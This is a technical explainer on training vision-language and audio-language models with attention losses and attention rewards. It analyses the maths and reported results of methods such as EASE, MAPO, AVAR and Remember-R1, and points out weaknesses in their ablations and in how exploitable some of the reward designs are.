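Suppose two heads have attention masses of 0.1 and 0.5 on the evidence. If the loss is the negative log of their average, a small gain in either head lowers the loss by the same amount. If the loss is the average of their separate negative logs, a small gain in the weaker head lowers it about five times as much as the same gain in the stronger one. Separate losses therefore push hardest on the heads that attend least to the evidence, and some of those may be useful for other things, such as tracking earlier text.

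### Training one token to find the evidence

The first stage of *Faithful-MR1*, called anchoring, is an example of these choices. The prompt follows the question with an instruction to capture the relevant visual cues in a special token named Focus, then reason step by step. The prompt stays the same after training, but the model no longer needs boxes.

Let $s$ be the share of the Focus token's attention that falls inside the boxes, for one head in one layer. The rest, $1-s$, goes everywhere else. If the desired split is $\tau$ inside and $1-\tau$ outside, the cross-entropy between the desired and actual splits is

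$$\ell(s) = -\tau \log s - (1-\tau)\log(1-s)$$

Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = \frac{s-\tau}{s(1-s)}$$

which is negative below the target and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at $s = \tau$. *Faithful-MR1* sets $\tau$ to 0.8. At an attention mass of 0.3, the loss is $0.8 \times 1.20 + 0.2 \times 0.36$, or about 1.03. At 0.8 it reaches its minimum of 0.50, and at 0.95 it is back up to 0.64.

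The target also limits how strongly the loss increases attention to the boxes. Raising the scores of all tokens in the boxes by the same small amount increases $s$ at a rate of $s(1-s)$. The loss therefore changes at a rate of $s - \tau$, which is −0.5 when $s$ is 0.3 and zero at the target. With a plain $-\log s$, the rate would be $-(1-s)$, which reaches zero only when the boxes have all of the attention. Stopping at 0.8 leaves the Focus token some attention for the question, which it needs to identify the relevant evidence.

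The full loss averages $\ell$ over heads in the last four layers and has a weight of 0.1. This stage trains on 6,000 solutions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated itself, filtered for correct answers and sound reasoning. Every trained version in the ablation below also went through the same outcome-only GRPO. DynaMath has ten visual variants of each problem, and its worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets all ten right.

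| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of seven benchmarks | DynaMath, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 20.4 |
| GRPO only | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 48.6 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning with Focus, then GRPO | 49.2 | 24.2 |

The Focus token and its loss together add 0.6 points over training on the same data without them. This gain is small, and the table has no error bars. It comes mostly from DynaMath and MathVision, while scores on MathVerse and MathVista fell slightly. The DynaMath improvement is encouraging because changing the picture changes the problem, but accuracy across variants is only indirect evidence that the model relies on its input.

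The weight of the attention loss also matters. A sweep on the 3-billion-parameter model measured robustness, defined as worst-case accuracy on DynaMath divided by average accuracy. Robustness was highest at a weight of 0.1, where it reached 35.9 percent, 3.3 points higher than with no attention loss. At a weight of 0.3, it was lower than with no attention loss.

A wider range of weights worked in Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's experiment. Every weight from 0.25 to 1.5 gave better results than training without the attention loss, and 1 gave the best. Hu and colleagues use 0.001. These numbers aren't comparable across methods because the losses have different scales and compete with different training objectives. *FOCUS* (2026), an object-localisation method unrelated to the Focus token, chooses its weight by grid search on validation data, which is safer than copying a published value.

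Gains can be much larger on narrow tasks that mainly require finding the right place. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the coordinates of a red cell in a 24-by-24 grid. Accuracy was 28.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.9 percent with the attention loss. Some of this gain carried over to pointing at objects in photographs, where the model trained on the grid with the attention loss scored 22.0 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 16.8 percent for the untrained model. The model already did well on RefCOCO, a standard test of finding described objects, and the loss added only 0.6 to 0.8 points there. These are all short-answer tasks, so the results show little about keeping a long chain of reasoning faithful to an image.

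### Training more attention to the whole image

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, supervise the amount of attention, without using boxes. They based their method, AVAR, on a comparison of ten models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each model, they computed a visual attention score. This is the attention from tokens in the user's question to the image, divided by their attention to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), averaged over all layers and heads. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks.

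The correlation is striking, but the models also differ in their training data and methods. The score is measured at question tokens, which come before the response, so it can't detect attention decay. It also averages ratios, so a few heads that place almost no attention on the system prompt can dominate it. For example, two heads with ratios of 0.2 and 20 average 10.1, although the first barely attends to the image.

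Luo and colleagues tested for a causal effect by changing attention without training. In every layer, they scaled up the contribution of image tokens and scaled down that of the system prompt. At the better settings, accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percent in the three models they tested. This suggests that attention allocation has some effect on accuracy, but one so small that most of the correlation probably has other causes.

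They also found that models first fine-tuned on text-only reasoning scored higher than models fine-tuned on multimodal solutions, whose scores stayed close to the base model's. They responded by creating new multimodal solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each image in detail, a text-only Qwen model reasoned from the description, and a smaller one inserted remarks such as "check the image again." The model that did the reasoning never saw the image, so these remarks don't record actual checking. They might still teach a model to look, but VisualSwap showed that models often write such remarks without using the image.

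AVAR then adds two losses in every layer and head. One is the negative log of the average weight on an image token, and the other is the log of the average weight on a system-prompt token. Both have a weight of 0.15, so their sum is

$$0.15\,\log\frac{\bar a_{\text{sys}}}{\bar a_{\text{img}}}$$

Minimising this raises nearly the same ratio that the visual attention score measures. A higher score after training therefore confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is not independent evidence that the model relies more on the image. The ablation adds one component at a time and reports average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

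| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Its visual attention score | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 7.5 | 37.2 |
| New solutions | 51.0 | 10.1 | 43.2 |
| New solutions and attention losses | 52.6 | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| The above, then RL with an attention reward | 56.1 | 18.9 | 46.7 |

The attention losses add 1.6 points in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama, less than the new solutions add in both cases. Part of the gain in Qwen came from reversing a drop on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. The new solutions alone lowered its score from 58.1 to 55.2, and the attention losses brought it back to 58.3. The last step adds the most for Qwen, but it introduces reinforcement learning and the attention reward together, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

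Attentive-CoT, by Sinha and colleagues, combines the $-\log m$ loss, which raises total attention, with a second term that discourages the model from settling on an answer early in its reasoning. They tested each term separately on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The attention term alone raised accuracy from 84.2 to 85.6 percent. It also shifted a lot of image attention from the answer to the reasoning, lowering the answer-to-reasoning ratio from 0.386 to 0.244.

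In this experiment, a large shift in attention came with little or no measurable increase in reliance on the image. Sinha and colleagues measured reliance as the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when a blank image replaces the real one and the reasoning text stays the same. The drop grew from 0.41 to 0.43, and their main results have standard deviations of up to 0.02 across three runs.

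The full method increased input reliance relative to ordinary fine-tuning in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Sinha and colleagues also covered the image region needed to answer each of 350 CLEVR questions that all the compared models had originally answered correctly. Confidence in the correct answer dropped by 60 points with the full method and 28 with ordinary fine-tuning. The test had no matched control, such as covering an irrelevant region of the same size, so part of the difference could come from the full method making models more sensitive to any damage to the image. The full method also includes the term against early answers, so these results do not show what the attention loss contributed.

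### Where the boxes come from

Losses that supervise where a model attends need a target location for each training example. In synthetic tasks, the target comes from the geometry. For example, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki know exactly where their lines cross because a program drew them. For photographs, they reuse existing box annotations and mark a line through the middle of each box, which avoids the background near its edges.

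For most reasoning datasets, another model has to draw the boxes. *Faithful-MR1* gives Gemini 3 Flash the image, the question and the correct answer, and asks for tight boxes around only the objects that prove the answer. The paper reports no human audit of these boxes. *Remember-R1* gives the same three inputs to Qwen-VL-Max. People then correct inaccurate boxes and discard or regenerate ambiguous examples. This process produced 38,657 annotated examples.

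Hu and colleagues use a longer process with several models:

1. GPT-4.1-mini lists the smallest set of visible things that a person would inspect to verify the answer.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions, finds each one. Qwen3.5-27B separately proposes its own box, and the pipeline merges the two if they overlap enough.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite checks whether each box contains relevant evidence, and the pipeline removes those it rejects.

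This produced about 128,000 annotated examples for $48 in fees to outside providers, not counting the cost of running the other models locally. Three master's students from outside the project audited 1,000 examples. They judged that 95.3 percent of the boxes contained relevant evidence and that the boxes covered 98.6 percent of the evidence needed.

Showing the annotator the answer helps it find the right object but can make the boxes too narrow. For the question about the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, an annotator that knows the answer may box only K8, but a solver has to compare K8 with the other points to know that it is the lowest. A loss based on that box would discourage the comparison. Audits should check for missing evidence as well as misplaced boxes, as this one did.

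Hu and colleagues also tested inaccurate boxes by shifting the boxes in half of the training examples until each overlapped its original by about 70 percent (the shared area divided by the combined area). Average accuracy fell from 81.8 to 81.2 percent, still above the 79.6 percent with no attention loss. Their target map fades gradually toward the edges of each box, which probably helps. With a hard-edged target, accuracy was only 79.3 percent even when the boxes were accurate.

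Training with boxes in the wrong place made the model less accurate than training with no attention loss. Accuracy was 76.2 percent with randomly placed boxes of the same size and 76.3 percent with boxes moved entirely off the evidence, both more than 3 points lower. The benefit therefore depends on directing the model's attention to roughly the right place, not just concentrating it. For a team with limited time to check annotations, finding boxes on the wrong object matters more than tightening loose ones. Questions about an image's overall style or mood may have no region to box and are better left out of the attention loss.

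## Adding an attention loss to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises attention to the image in some models even without an attention loss. Comparing a model trained with the loss to the same model before RL would therefore attribute RL's own effect to the loss. The useful comparison is with a model given the same RL training on the same data without the loss.

### What outcome-only RL does to attention

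*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares checkpoints from before and after RL in three published training recipes. All three use Qwen models and apply supervised fine-tuning before RL. In each, RL increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens in the middle and later layers but left it about the same in the early layers.

Models didn't reliably use the image more when their attention to it rose. Li and colleagues measured vision by the share of questions that a model answers correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one. After RL, this score fell from 47 to 42 in one recipe and from 40 to 35 in another, and rose from 44 to 50 in the third. The two falls show that more attention to the image can come with fewer answers that need it. They don't prove that vision got worse, because a model can also lose points on this measure by getting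 better at guessing without the image.

The increase in attention to the image can also be very small. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four interactive environments, including the grid puzzles FrozenLake and Sokoban. Over training, the ratio of the average attention on an image token to the average on a token of any kind rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while accuracy on simple questions about the scenes improved by up to about 11 points.

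To find out where that improvement came from, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal vectors to predict facts such as the number of holes in a FrozenLake map. Probe accuracy on the vision encoder stayed between 66 and 69 percent throughout, while accuracy on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81 to 92 percent. RL apparently improved how the language model used existing visual features.

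Part of this effect comes from attention. When Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of the untrained model's layers, FrozenLake accuracy rose from 28.9 to 33.9 percent, and accuracy in the other environments rose by 1 to 3 points. Adding the same kind of constant to checkpoints already trained with RL raised FrozenLake accuracy by 3.9 to 7.8 points. So outcome-only RL improved attention but did not bring it to the best setting, and an attention loss could improve it further. However, the test questions were short and about game scenes, and the constant was tuned on questions of the same kind.

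The strength of the baseline also depends on the training questions. Ye and colleagues added captions containing the answers to their coordinate-plot questions, and kept the images, reward and amount of training the same. The gain in finding the right point shrank by nearly two thirds. An attention loss tested only on questions that models can answer without the image may be making up for a weakness that better questions would have fixed.

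### Two routes to the attention weights

An attention loss and the ordinary policy loss both change attention by gradient descent, but only the attention loss is computed directly from the attention weights. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perception or Reasoning?* that the policy loss depends on attention only through the model's next-token probabilities. This holds even when a method gives larger rewards for accurate perception or puts more weight on visually important tokens.

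The algebra of a single head shows the difference. Let $z_{t,j}$ be the score of image token $j$ before the softmax, and let $g$ be the direction in which changing the head's output $o_t$ would reduce the policy loss fastest. The policy loss then pushes the score up in proportion to

$$a_{t,j}\,(v_j - o_t)\cdot g$$

With an attention loss of $-\log m$, where $m$ is the attention mass on the image, the push is instead

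$$a_{t,j}\,\frac{1-m}{m}$$

The value vector $v_j$ appears only in the first expression. In the three-token example used to introduce attention, the image token has a weight of 0.67 and a value of (10, 0), and the head's output is (7.6, 3.3). If increasing the output's second coordinate would make a rewarded word more likely, the policy loss lowers the image token's score, because the token's value has a second coordinate of 0, below the output's 3.3. The attention loss raises that score whatever the token's value is.

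An attention loss on one layer sends no gradient to that layer's value matrix, because the layer's attention weights don't depend on its values. Within that layer, the attention loss can train a head to attend to the image, but only the policy loss can train what information the head extracts from it. Both losses train the layer's query and key matrices and all the earlier layers, which compute the inputs to those matrices. GRPO's KL penalty compares next-token probabilities, so it penalizes a shift in attention only to the extent that the shift changes those probabilities.

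Yang and colleagues tested whether supervising attention directly matters in practice. For each model and benchmark, they estimated perceptual headroom, the share of the model's errors that disappear when a stronger model describes the image for it. Gains from RL tended to be smaller where this headroom was larger. Strengthening direct attention supervision produced systematically larger gains on benchmarks with more headroom, but strengthening two methods that work through rewards or token weights did not. The headroom estimate is generous because it counts an error if the model answers correctly in any of four tries (with two different describers, each with and without the original image). The results are also trends across many benchmarks, so they can't predict the result on any one of them.

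### EASE: training where correct responses look

EASE, the method by Hu and colleagues that supervises where attention goes within an image, adds a direct loss to DAPO. It first turns each evidence box into a smooth target by placing a two-dimensional Gaussian at the box's centre. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, the standard deviations are $w/4$ and $h/4$. The edges of the box are two standard deviations from the centre, so about 91 percent of the Gaussian lies inside. EASE then evaluates the Gaussian at the centre of each image token and rescales the results to sum to 1.

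If there are $K$ boxes, EASE averages their distributions $G_k$, so a small box counts as much as a large one. It then mixes in a little uniform attention over all $N$ image tokens:

$$P_{\text{target}}(v) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(v) + 0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{N}$$

EASE measures the model's attention at the layer two thirds of the way up, applying the softmax over image tokens alone and averaging the heads. This gives a distribution $P_t(v)$ over image tokens $v$ for each response token $t$. The loss for that token is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \parallel P_{\text{target}})$.

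Suppose an image has 100 tokens and the evidence covers 10 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, spread the Gaussian's mass evenly over those 10. The target is then 0.091 for each evidence token and 0.001 for each of the others. If a response token puts 30 percent of its image attention on the evidence, spread evenly, the loss is

$$0.3\log\frac{0.03}{0.091} + 0.7\log\frac{0.0078}{0.001} \approx 1.10$$

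At 80 percent, the loss is 0.06. The uniform part of the target limits the second term. Without it, the target would be almost zero far from the box, and even a little attention there would produce a huge penalty.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when a question has two pieces of evidence. If each piece covers five tokens and the response token attends to only one piece, the loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \parallel P_{\text{target}})$ is about 0.8. The opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{target}} \parallel P_t)$, would penalise ignoring the other piece much more heavily. Hu and colleagues got slightly better results with the first direction, which penalises this less, perhaps because a sentence of reasoning often concerns only one object.

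EASE applies the attention loss only to rollouts with a correct answer, a rule known as a reward gate. It samples up to 64 tokens from each correct rollout and averages their losses, then averages the results over the correct rollouts in the group. It multiplies this second average by 0.001 and adds it to the DAPO loss. Because of the second average, a single correct rollout in a group gets the full weight, while four correct rollouts get a quarter each.

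EASE doesn't specifically target late reasoning. It doesn't favour later tokens when it samples, and its loss doesn't change if total attention to the image decays but stays distributed over the same regions. Hu and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether a model attends to the right part of the image than of whether that attention lasts through long reasoning.

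### What EASE adds to DAPO

Hu and colleagues trained three models with and without the attention loss, using the same questions and answer checker. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks covering perception, hallucination, mathematics and logic.

| Model | Untrained | DAPO | DAPO with EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

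EASE's gains over DAPO are 2.9, 3.1 and 2.5 points, between a third and a half of what DAPO added. EASE scored higher on every benchmark with every model. The largest gain for the 7B model was on MathVista, where DAPO had raised the score only from 68.5 to 68.7 and EASE raised it to 75.2. The results have no error bars, and 11 scores from one trained model aren't independent, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the pattern is the same in all three models.

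EASE's margin over other methods for improving perception is smaller. On six benchmarks, the 7B model trained with EASE averaged 66.0, compared with a reported 65.2 for VGPO, which adjusts advantages using a measure of visual focus. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

EASE may also make the written reasoning more accurate. On questions that EASE and DAPO both answered correctly, GPT-5.4-mini compared their responses without knowing which method had produced them. It preferred EASE 83 percent of the time and DAPO 5 percent. The judge saw the annotated evidence and considered whether the reasoning was grounded in it. This tests the written reasoning, not whether the model relied on the input, which Hu and colleagues measured separately by masking the evidence.

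The benefit disappears easily in the ablations, which use Qwen3-VL-4B and report the average score on three of the benchmarks: V* (visual search), HallusionBench and MMK12 (school-level problems).

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| EASE | 81.8 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 81.0 |
| Only questions with several boxes | 80.6 |
| Only questions with one box | 80.4 |
| No uniform part in the target | 79.8 |
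| DAPO, no attention loss | 79.6 |
| Hard-edged boxes | 79.3 |
| No reward gate | 78.4 |

The gate matters most of these. Without it, the model did 1.2 points worse than with no attention loss. Hu and colleagues explain that a wrong response can pair its text with the evidence misleadingly. If a response describes a red cup as blue, for instance, the ungated loss still trains the model to attend to the cup while writing that description. Including wrong responses probably didn't make the loss too strong overall, because EASE averages over the rollouts it includes.

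Although EASE gates its attention loss on correct answers, it improved on DAPO more for the hardest questions than for the easiest. Hu and colleagues measured difficulty by having Qwen3-VL-4B attempt each question eight times before training. On questions the model always got wrong, EASE beat DAPO by 3.4 points, and 78.5 percent of the groups sampled during training contained a correct rollout. The gain was 1.6 points on questions the model got right seven or eight times. Across all questions, 47.4 percent of rollouts passed the gate.

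Mixing questions that have one box with questions that have several also helped. Training only on single boxes hurt performance most on MMK12, where problems often combine several visual clues. Training only on multiple boxes hurt performance most on V*, where the task is to find one small thing.

### MAPO: penalising neglect late in the response

In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) target attention decay directly. Their method, MAPO, is designed for recordings, and they tested it on Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. MAPO modifies GRPO by reweighting the policy loss so that tokens affected by the audio count more, and by adding an attention loss.

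Both use the difference between the model's uncertainty about the next token without the recording and with it:

$$\Delta h_t = H(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) - H(\text{next token} \mid \text{text and audio})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and larger when many words are plausible. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the text-only value. The policy loss gives more weight to tokens with a large $|\Delta h_t|$.

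The attention loss starts with $a_t$, the attention mass on the audio. In each of the last five layers, MAPO takes the head that attends most to the audio, then averages the five values. Only these five heads get a direct gradient at any token, so the method doesn't force every head to listen. In a response of $T$ tokens, the penalty for token $t$ is

$$w_t \cdot \frac{t}{T} \cdot \bigl(-\log(a_t + \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

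The fraction $t/T$ makes the penalty grow with position. A part-of-speech filter sets the weight $w_t$ to zero unless the word is a noun, verb, adjective, adverb, number or unclassified word, such as an imitation of a sound. For the remaining words, an inverse relevance weight makes $w_t$ larger where $|\Delta h_t|$ is small. MAPO scales these weights to average 1 and caps them at 5.

MAPO then averages the penalties over the words that passed the filter and multiplies the average by the size of the rollout's advantage. It uses the full result for wrong answers and a tenth of it for right answers, a rule Xiao and colleagues call a soft task-failure gate. They cap the multiplier at 3 and give the attention loss a weight of $\eta = 0.1$.

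Consider two nouns in a 1,000-token response, both with $w_t = 1$. The first is token 100, with an audio attention mass of 0.30. The second is token 900, where the mass has fallen to 0.05. The recommended settings list a single $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, and the example assumes that it applies here. The penalties are

$$0.1 \times (-\log 0.40) \approx 0.09, \qquad 0.9 \times (-\log 0.15) \approx 1.71$$

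The late token's penalty is about 19 times as large as the earlier token's. Its position accounts for a factor of 9, and its lower attention accounts for the rest. In a wrong rollout with an advantage of −1, both penalties apply in full. In a right one with an advantage of +1, they shrink to 0.009 for the earlier token and 0.17 for the late one.

A large penalty doesn't always produce a large correction, however. If all five heads have the same attention mass $a_t$, raising their audio scores together lowers the penalty at a rate of

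$$w_t \cdot \frac{t}{T} \cdot \frac{a_t(1-a_t)}{a_t+\varepsilon}$$

This rate is 0.05 for the early token and 0.29 for the late one. But if the late token's attention mass had fallen to 0.001, its rate would be only 0.009, although its penalty would be even higher. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, the same token's rate would be about 0.8. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 therefore weakens the correction where attention has collapsed. Anyone reusing this loss should check which value applies inside the logarithm.

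### Does the penalty fall on tokens that need no audio?

The inverse relevance weight seems backwards at first, because a small $|\Delta h_t|$ means that the recording hardly changes the model's uncertainty, as one would expect for a word unrelated to the recording. For example, the word "options" in "next, evaluate the options" passes the part-of-speech filter but does not depend on the audio.

Xiao and colleagues interpret a low value differently. For a content word, they take it as a sign that the model has stopped using the audio and is relying on its own text. Weighting the policy loss toward tokens that already depend on the audio can't fix this, so the attention loss concentrates on the other tokens, with the aim of making them depend on the audio too. The filter is supposed to remove words for which attending to the audio would be unnatural.

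Both interpretations must be right for some words, and $\Delta h_t$ can't distinguish between them. It can also miss dependence on the audio. Suppose the model gives "sad" a probability of 90 percent and "happy" 10 percent with the recording, and the reverse without it. The two entropies are equal, so $\Delta h_t$ is zero, even though the recording changes which word is more likely. The KL divergence that *Faithful-MR1* uses would be large in this case, which makes it a better measure of dependence on the audio.

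MAPO's inverse weight has little effect in practice. Before scaling, it equals $\exp(-|\Delta h_t|/\log T)$. For a response of 477 tokens, the average length under GRPO in one of the training comparisons, $\log T$ is about 6.2. A $|\Delta h_t|$ of 2, roughly the difference between certainty and an even choice among seven words, then lowers the weight by only 28 percent. The weight is highest for tokens whose uncertainty the audio doesn't affect, but not by much. The position factor and the part-of-speech filter affect where the loss applies far more.

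With full fine-tuning, removing the filter lowered MAPO's average on four audio benchmarks from 73.25 to 72.39, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.22 across three runs. MAPO without the filter still scored higher than GRPO, which averaged 70.95.

### What MAPO's attention loss contributes

The four benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR, MMSU and MMAU-Pro, cover speech, music and other sounds. Xiao and colleagues separated the effects of MAPO's two changes only in experiments with LoRA, which makes fine-tuning less computationally demanding by training small added matrices. GRPO averaged 69.48. Reweighting the policy loss raised this to 70.46, and adding the attention loss raised it to 71.39, with improvements on all four benchmarks. The attention loss therefore adds 0.93 points, about half of MAPO's gain over GRPO.

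With full fine-tuning, MAPO beat GRPO by 2.30 points, but there is no version with reweighting alone, so the share due to attention is unknown. Most of the gap appeared in the second stage of training. After the first stage, which used a dataset of basic sound events, MAPO scored 71.88 and GRPO 70.94. The second stage, which used a more varied set of 29,000 questions, raised MAPO to 73.25 and left GRPO where it was.

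The thinking model averages 70.2 on these benchmarks before training, and MAPO raises that by 3 points. But Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, the version tuned for direct answers, averages 71.7 without this training, and it scores almost the same as MAPO on MMAR (70.80 against 70.83). Some of MAPO's gain may therefore come from recovering what the thinking version had lost. Another trained model, Audio-DeepThinker, does better than MAPO on MMAR (74.0 against 70.83) and MMAU (78.5 against 77.8), but worse on MMSU (77.3 against 79.4).

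Accuracy at following instructions about audio, one category of MMAU-Pro, rose from 62 to 95 percent, far more than in any other category. Accuracy on closed-ended questions rose from 59.6 to 62.0 percent. The Instruct model already scores 90 percent on the instruction category, so the large gain there probably comes more from following instructions better than from perceiving the audio better.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether MAPO changes attention by more than dilution would explain. They measured the per-token correction $r_t$, on a log scale, just before and just after each response moved from describing the recording to reasoning about the question. In the untrained model, it fell by 0.31, so an audio token lost about 27 percent of its relative weight. In the MAPO model, it rose by 0.03. Raw attention mass fell in both models.

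This is evidence that dilution explains only part of the attention decay in audio, and that MAPO training can prevent the rest. However, the comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the attention loss from that of the rest of the training. To test whether answers also came to depend more on the audio, Xiao and colleagues silenced and replaced recordings.

### When the attention loss is too strong

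The training curves for MAPO show how strengthening the attention loss affects the main task. The values below come from a comparison over 800 steps.

| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Average response length (tokens) | Mean audio attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.757 | 477 | not reported |
| Reweighting only ($\eta = 0$) | 0.790 | 434 | 0.025 |
| $\eta = 0.05$ | 0.778 | 473 | 0.132 |
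| $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.768 | 525 | 0.360 |
| $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.742 | 542 | 0.329 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 increased audio attention about fourteenfold and made the model slightly less accurate on its training questions. Raising it to 0.5 didn't increase attention further, and accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO. At the two larger weights, most of the change in attention happened within the first 150 to 200 steps.

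Xiao and colleagues argue that the attention loss is worth the drop in training accuracy because it discourages shortcuts that wouldn't generalise. Their LoRA result supports this, since adding the attention loss improved scores on new benchmarks. But they don't report benchmark scores for each weight, so the curves can't show at which weight the benefit ends. They also treat the longer responses as a sign of sustained reasoning, but length alone can't establish that.

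The same limit appears in EASE, where a moderate weight on the attention loss improved accuracy and very large weights reduced it. Comparing the gradient sizes of the policy and attention losses on their shared parameters is more informative for choosing a weight than comparing the loss values. The values are misleading because advantages within a group sum to zero, so the policy loss can be close to zero while its gradient is large.

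The KL penalty also affects this balance. Its coefficient is 0.002 in MAPO and 0.04 in *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026), which also uses attention weights in RL. A stronger penalty further discourages attention changes that would alter the text, so a weight for the attention loss that works with one coefficient may be wrong for another.

Training with MAPO took only 11 percent longer than with GRPO (15.96 hours compared with 14.34, for 499 steps on 24 GPUs). MAPO limits this overhead partly by storing full attention matrices only for the five supervised layers. Neither MAPO nor EASE adds computation at inference, except through any change in response length.

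An attention loss also needs reasoning to act on. When Xiao and colleagues started from the Instruct model, GRPO shortened its average reasoning from 62.6 words to 1.75, while accuracy on the training questions kept rising. By the end, a typical response had "sheep" as both its reasoning and its answer. MAPO kept the reasoning at 53.7 words, but accuracy on MMAU went from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. MAPO's extra terms had almost no effect because there was little meaningful text to supervise. Monitoring only the reward would not have revealed this failure, so it's worth tracking response length and reading samples as well.

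### Supervising successes or failures

EASE trains attention only in correct rollouts, on the grounds that they are reliable demonstrations, whereas MAPO trains it mainly in wrong ones, to avoid disturbing reasoning that already works.

The difference makes some sense given what each loss encourages. EASE trains the model to attend to a particular place, which helps only if the text at that point concerns what is there. MAPO encourages attention only to the recording as a whole, which could help when a response is wrong because the model attended too little to the recording. But a wrong answer can also come from bad reasoning about sounds the model identified correctly, and MAPO penalises that response in the same way.

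Because MAPO multiplies a wrong response's attention loss by the size of its advantage, it gives the most weight to a rare failure on a question that the model usually gets right. In a group of eight rollouts whose rewards differ only in correctness, a single wrong response has an advantage of about −2.65, so its attention loss is multiplied by 2.65 (leaving out the small constant that stabilises the advantage). If seven are wrong, the multiplier for each is 0.38. If all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and so is the attention loss. EASE also drops such groups, so neither method helps with a question as long as the model never answers it correctly.

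GRAD, Yang and colleagues' method, combines elements of both. It takes the best rollout in each group and trains the weaker ones to match its attention to the image. This requires no boxes and gives failed rollouts a specific target. Yang and colleagues report consistent improvements for two model sizes on seven benchmarks. However, if the best rollout guessed the right answer without using the relevant part of the image, GRAD will still train the others to match its attention.

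The experiments don't show which gate is best. Hu and colleagues tested EASE with its gate and without one, but not with a gate on failures. Xiao and colleagues removed the part-of-speech filter but not the failure gate. For a loss that targets specific boxes, the 3.4-point drop without a gate is a good reason to start with correct rollouts only. For a loss on total attention, a team would have to compare correct rollouts, wrong rollouts and all rollouts on its own data, with the total strength of the loss held constant.

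## Using attention as a reward

An attention loss adjusts attention weights directly by gradient descent, while an attention reward trains the model through the text it writes. After the model finishes a response, the training program computes a score from its attention weights and adds it to the rollout's reward. The score is treated as a constant, so no gradient flows from it back through the attention weights. It can only make the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely and those of low-scoring rollouts less likely.

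Suppose a model answers a question in one of two styles, equally often. When it describes the picture as it goes, its average attention mass on the image is 0.12. When it goes straight to formulas, the average is 0.04, so the overall average is 0.08. If an attention reward leads the model to choose the descriptive style 90 percent of the time, the overall average rises to 0.112, although the model attends exactly as before within each style.

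Training on a reward can also change the model's attention on a given text. This happens only through the policy loss, so attention changes only where that makes the rewarded text more likely.

A reward also doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can use thresholds, exact word matches or the output of an object detector. But it compresses a whole response into one number. Yang and colleagues' results also favoured direct supervision on benchmarks where perception causes many of the errors.

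### Rewarding attention late in the response

*Remember-R1* targets attention decay with a reward that compares the two ends of a response. Let $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ be the average attention mass on the image in the first and last windows of the response, each a fixed fraction of its length. The reward is

$$r_{\text{mem}} = 1 + \mu_{\text{end}} - \mu_{\text{start}}$$

This reward measures the change in attention, so a model can raise its score by attending less to the image at the start. A response whose attention mass falls from 0.20 to 0.15 scores 0.95, while one that stays at 0.10 scores 1.00, even though it attends less to the image at both the start and the end.

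Dilution also makes this reward higher for short responses. In the earlier example of a model that weights all tokens equally, the image's attention mass falls from 0.83 to 0.59 after 500 written tokens and to 0.19 after 4,000, so the 500-token response scores about 0.76 and the 4,000-token response about 0.36.

Two other rewards accompany this one. The region reward is

$$r_{\text{region}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,R_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} t}$$

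where $R_t$ is the evidence region's share of the attention on the image at token $t$. Later tokens count more. Because $R_t$ is a share, it can be high when the image as a whole gets almost no attention.

The keyword reward doesn't involve attention. An annotating model lists a set $K$ of short phrases for things visible in the image, such as "cube" or "leftmost bar," and people check the list. The reward is

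$$r_{\text{voc}} = \min\Bigl(1,\ \frac{c}{|K|} \sum_{k\ \text{mentioned}} \frac{\tau_k}{T}\Bigr)$$

where $\tau_k$ is the position at which phrase $k$ last appears, $T$ is the response length (with a minimum for very short responses) and $c$ is a scaling constant. With $c = 1$, naming every phrase near the end earns almost the full reward, while naming them all in the first tenth earns at most 0.1. The phrases come from the image alone, so a model could score well by finishing its reasoning with a list of everything in the picture, relevant or not.

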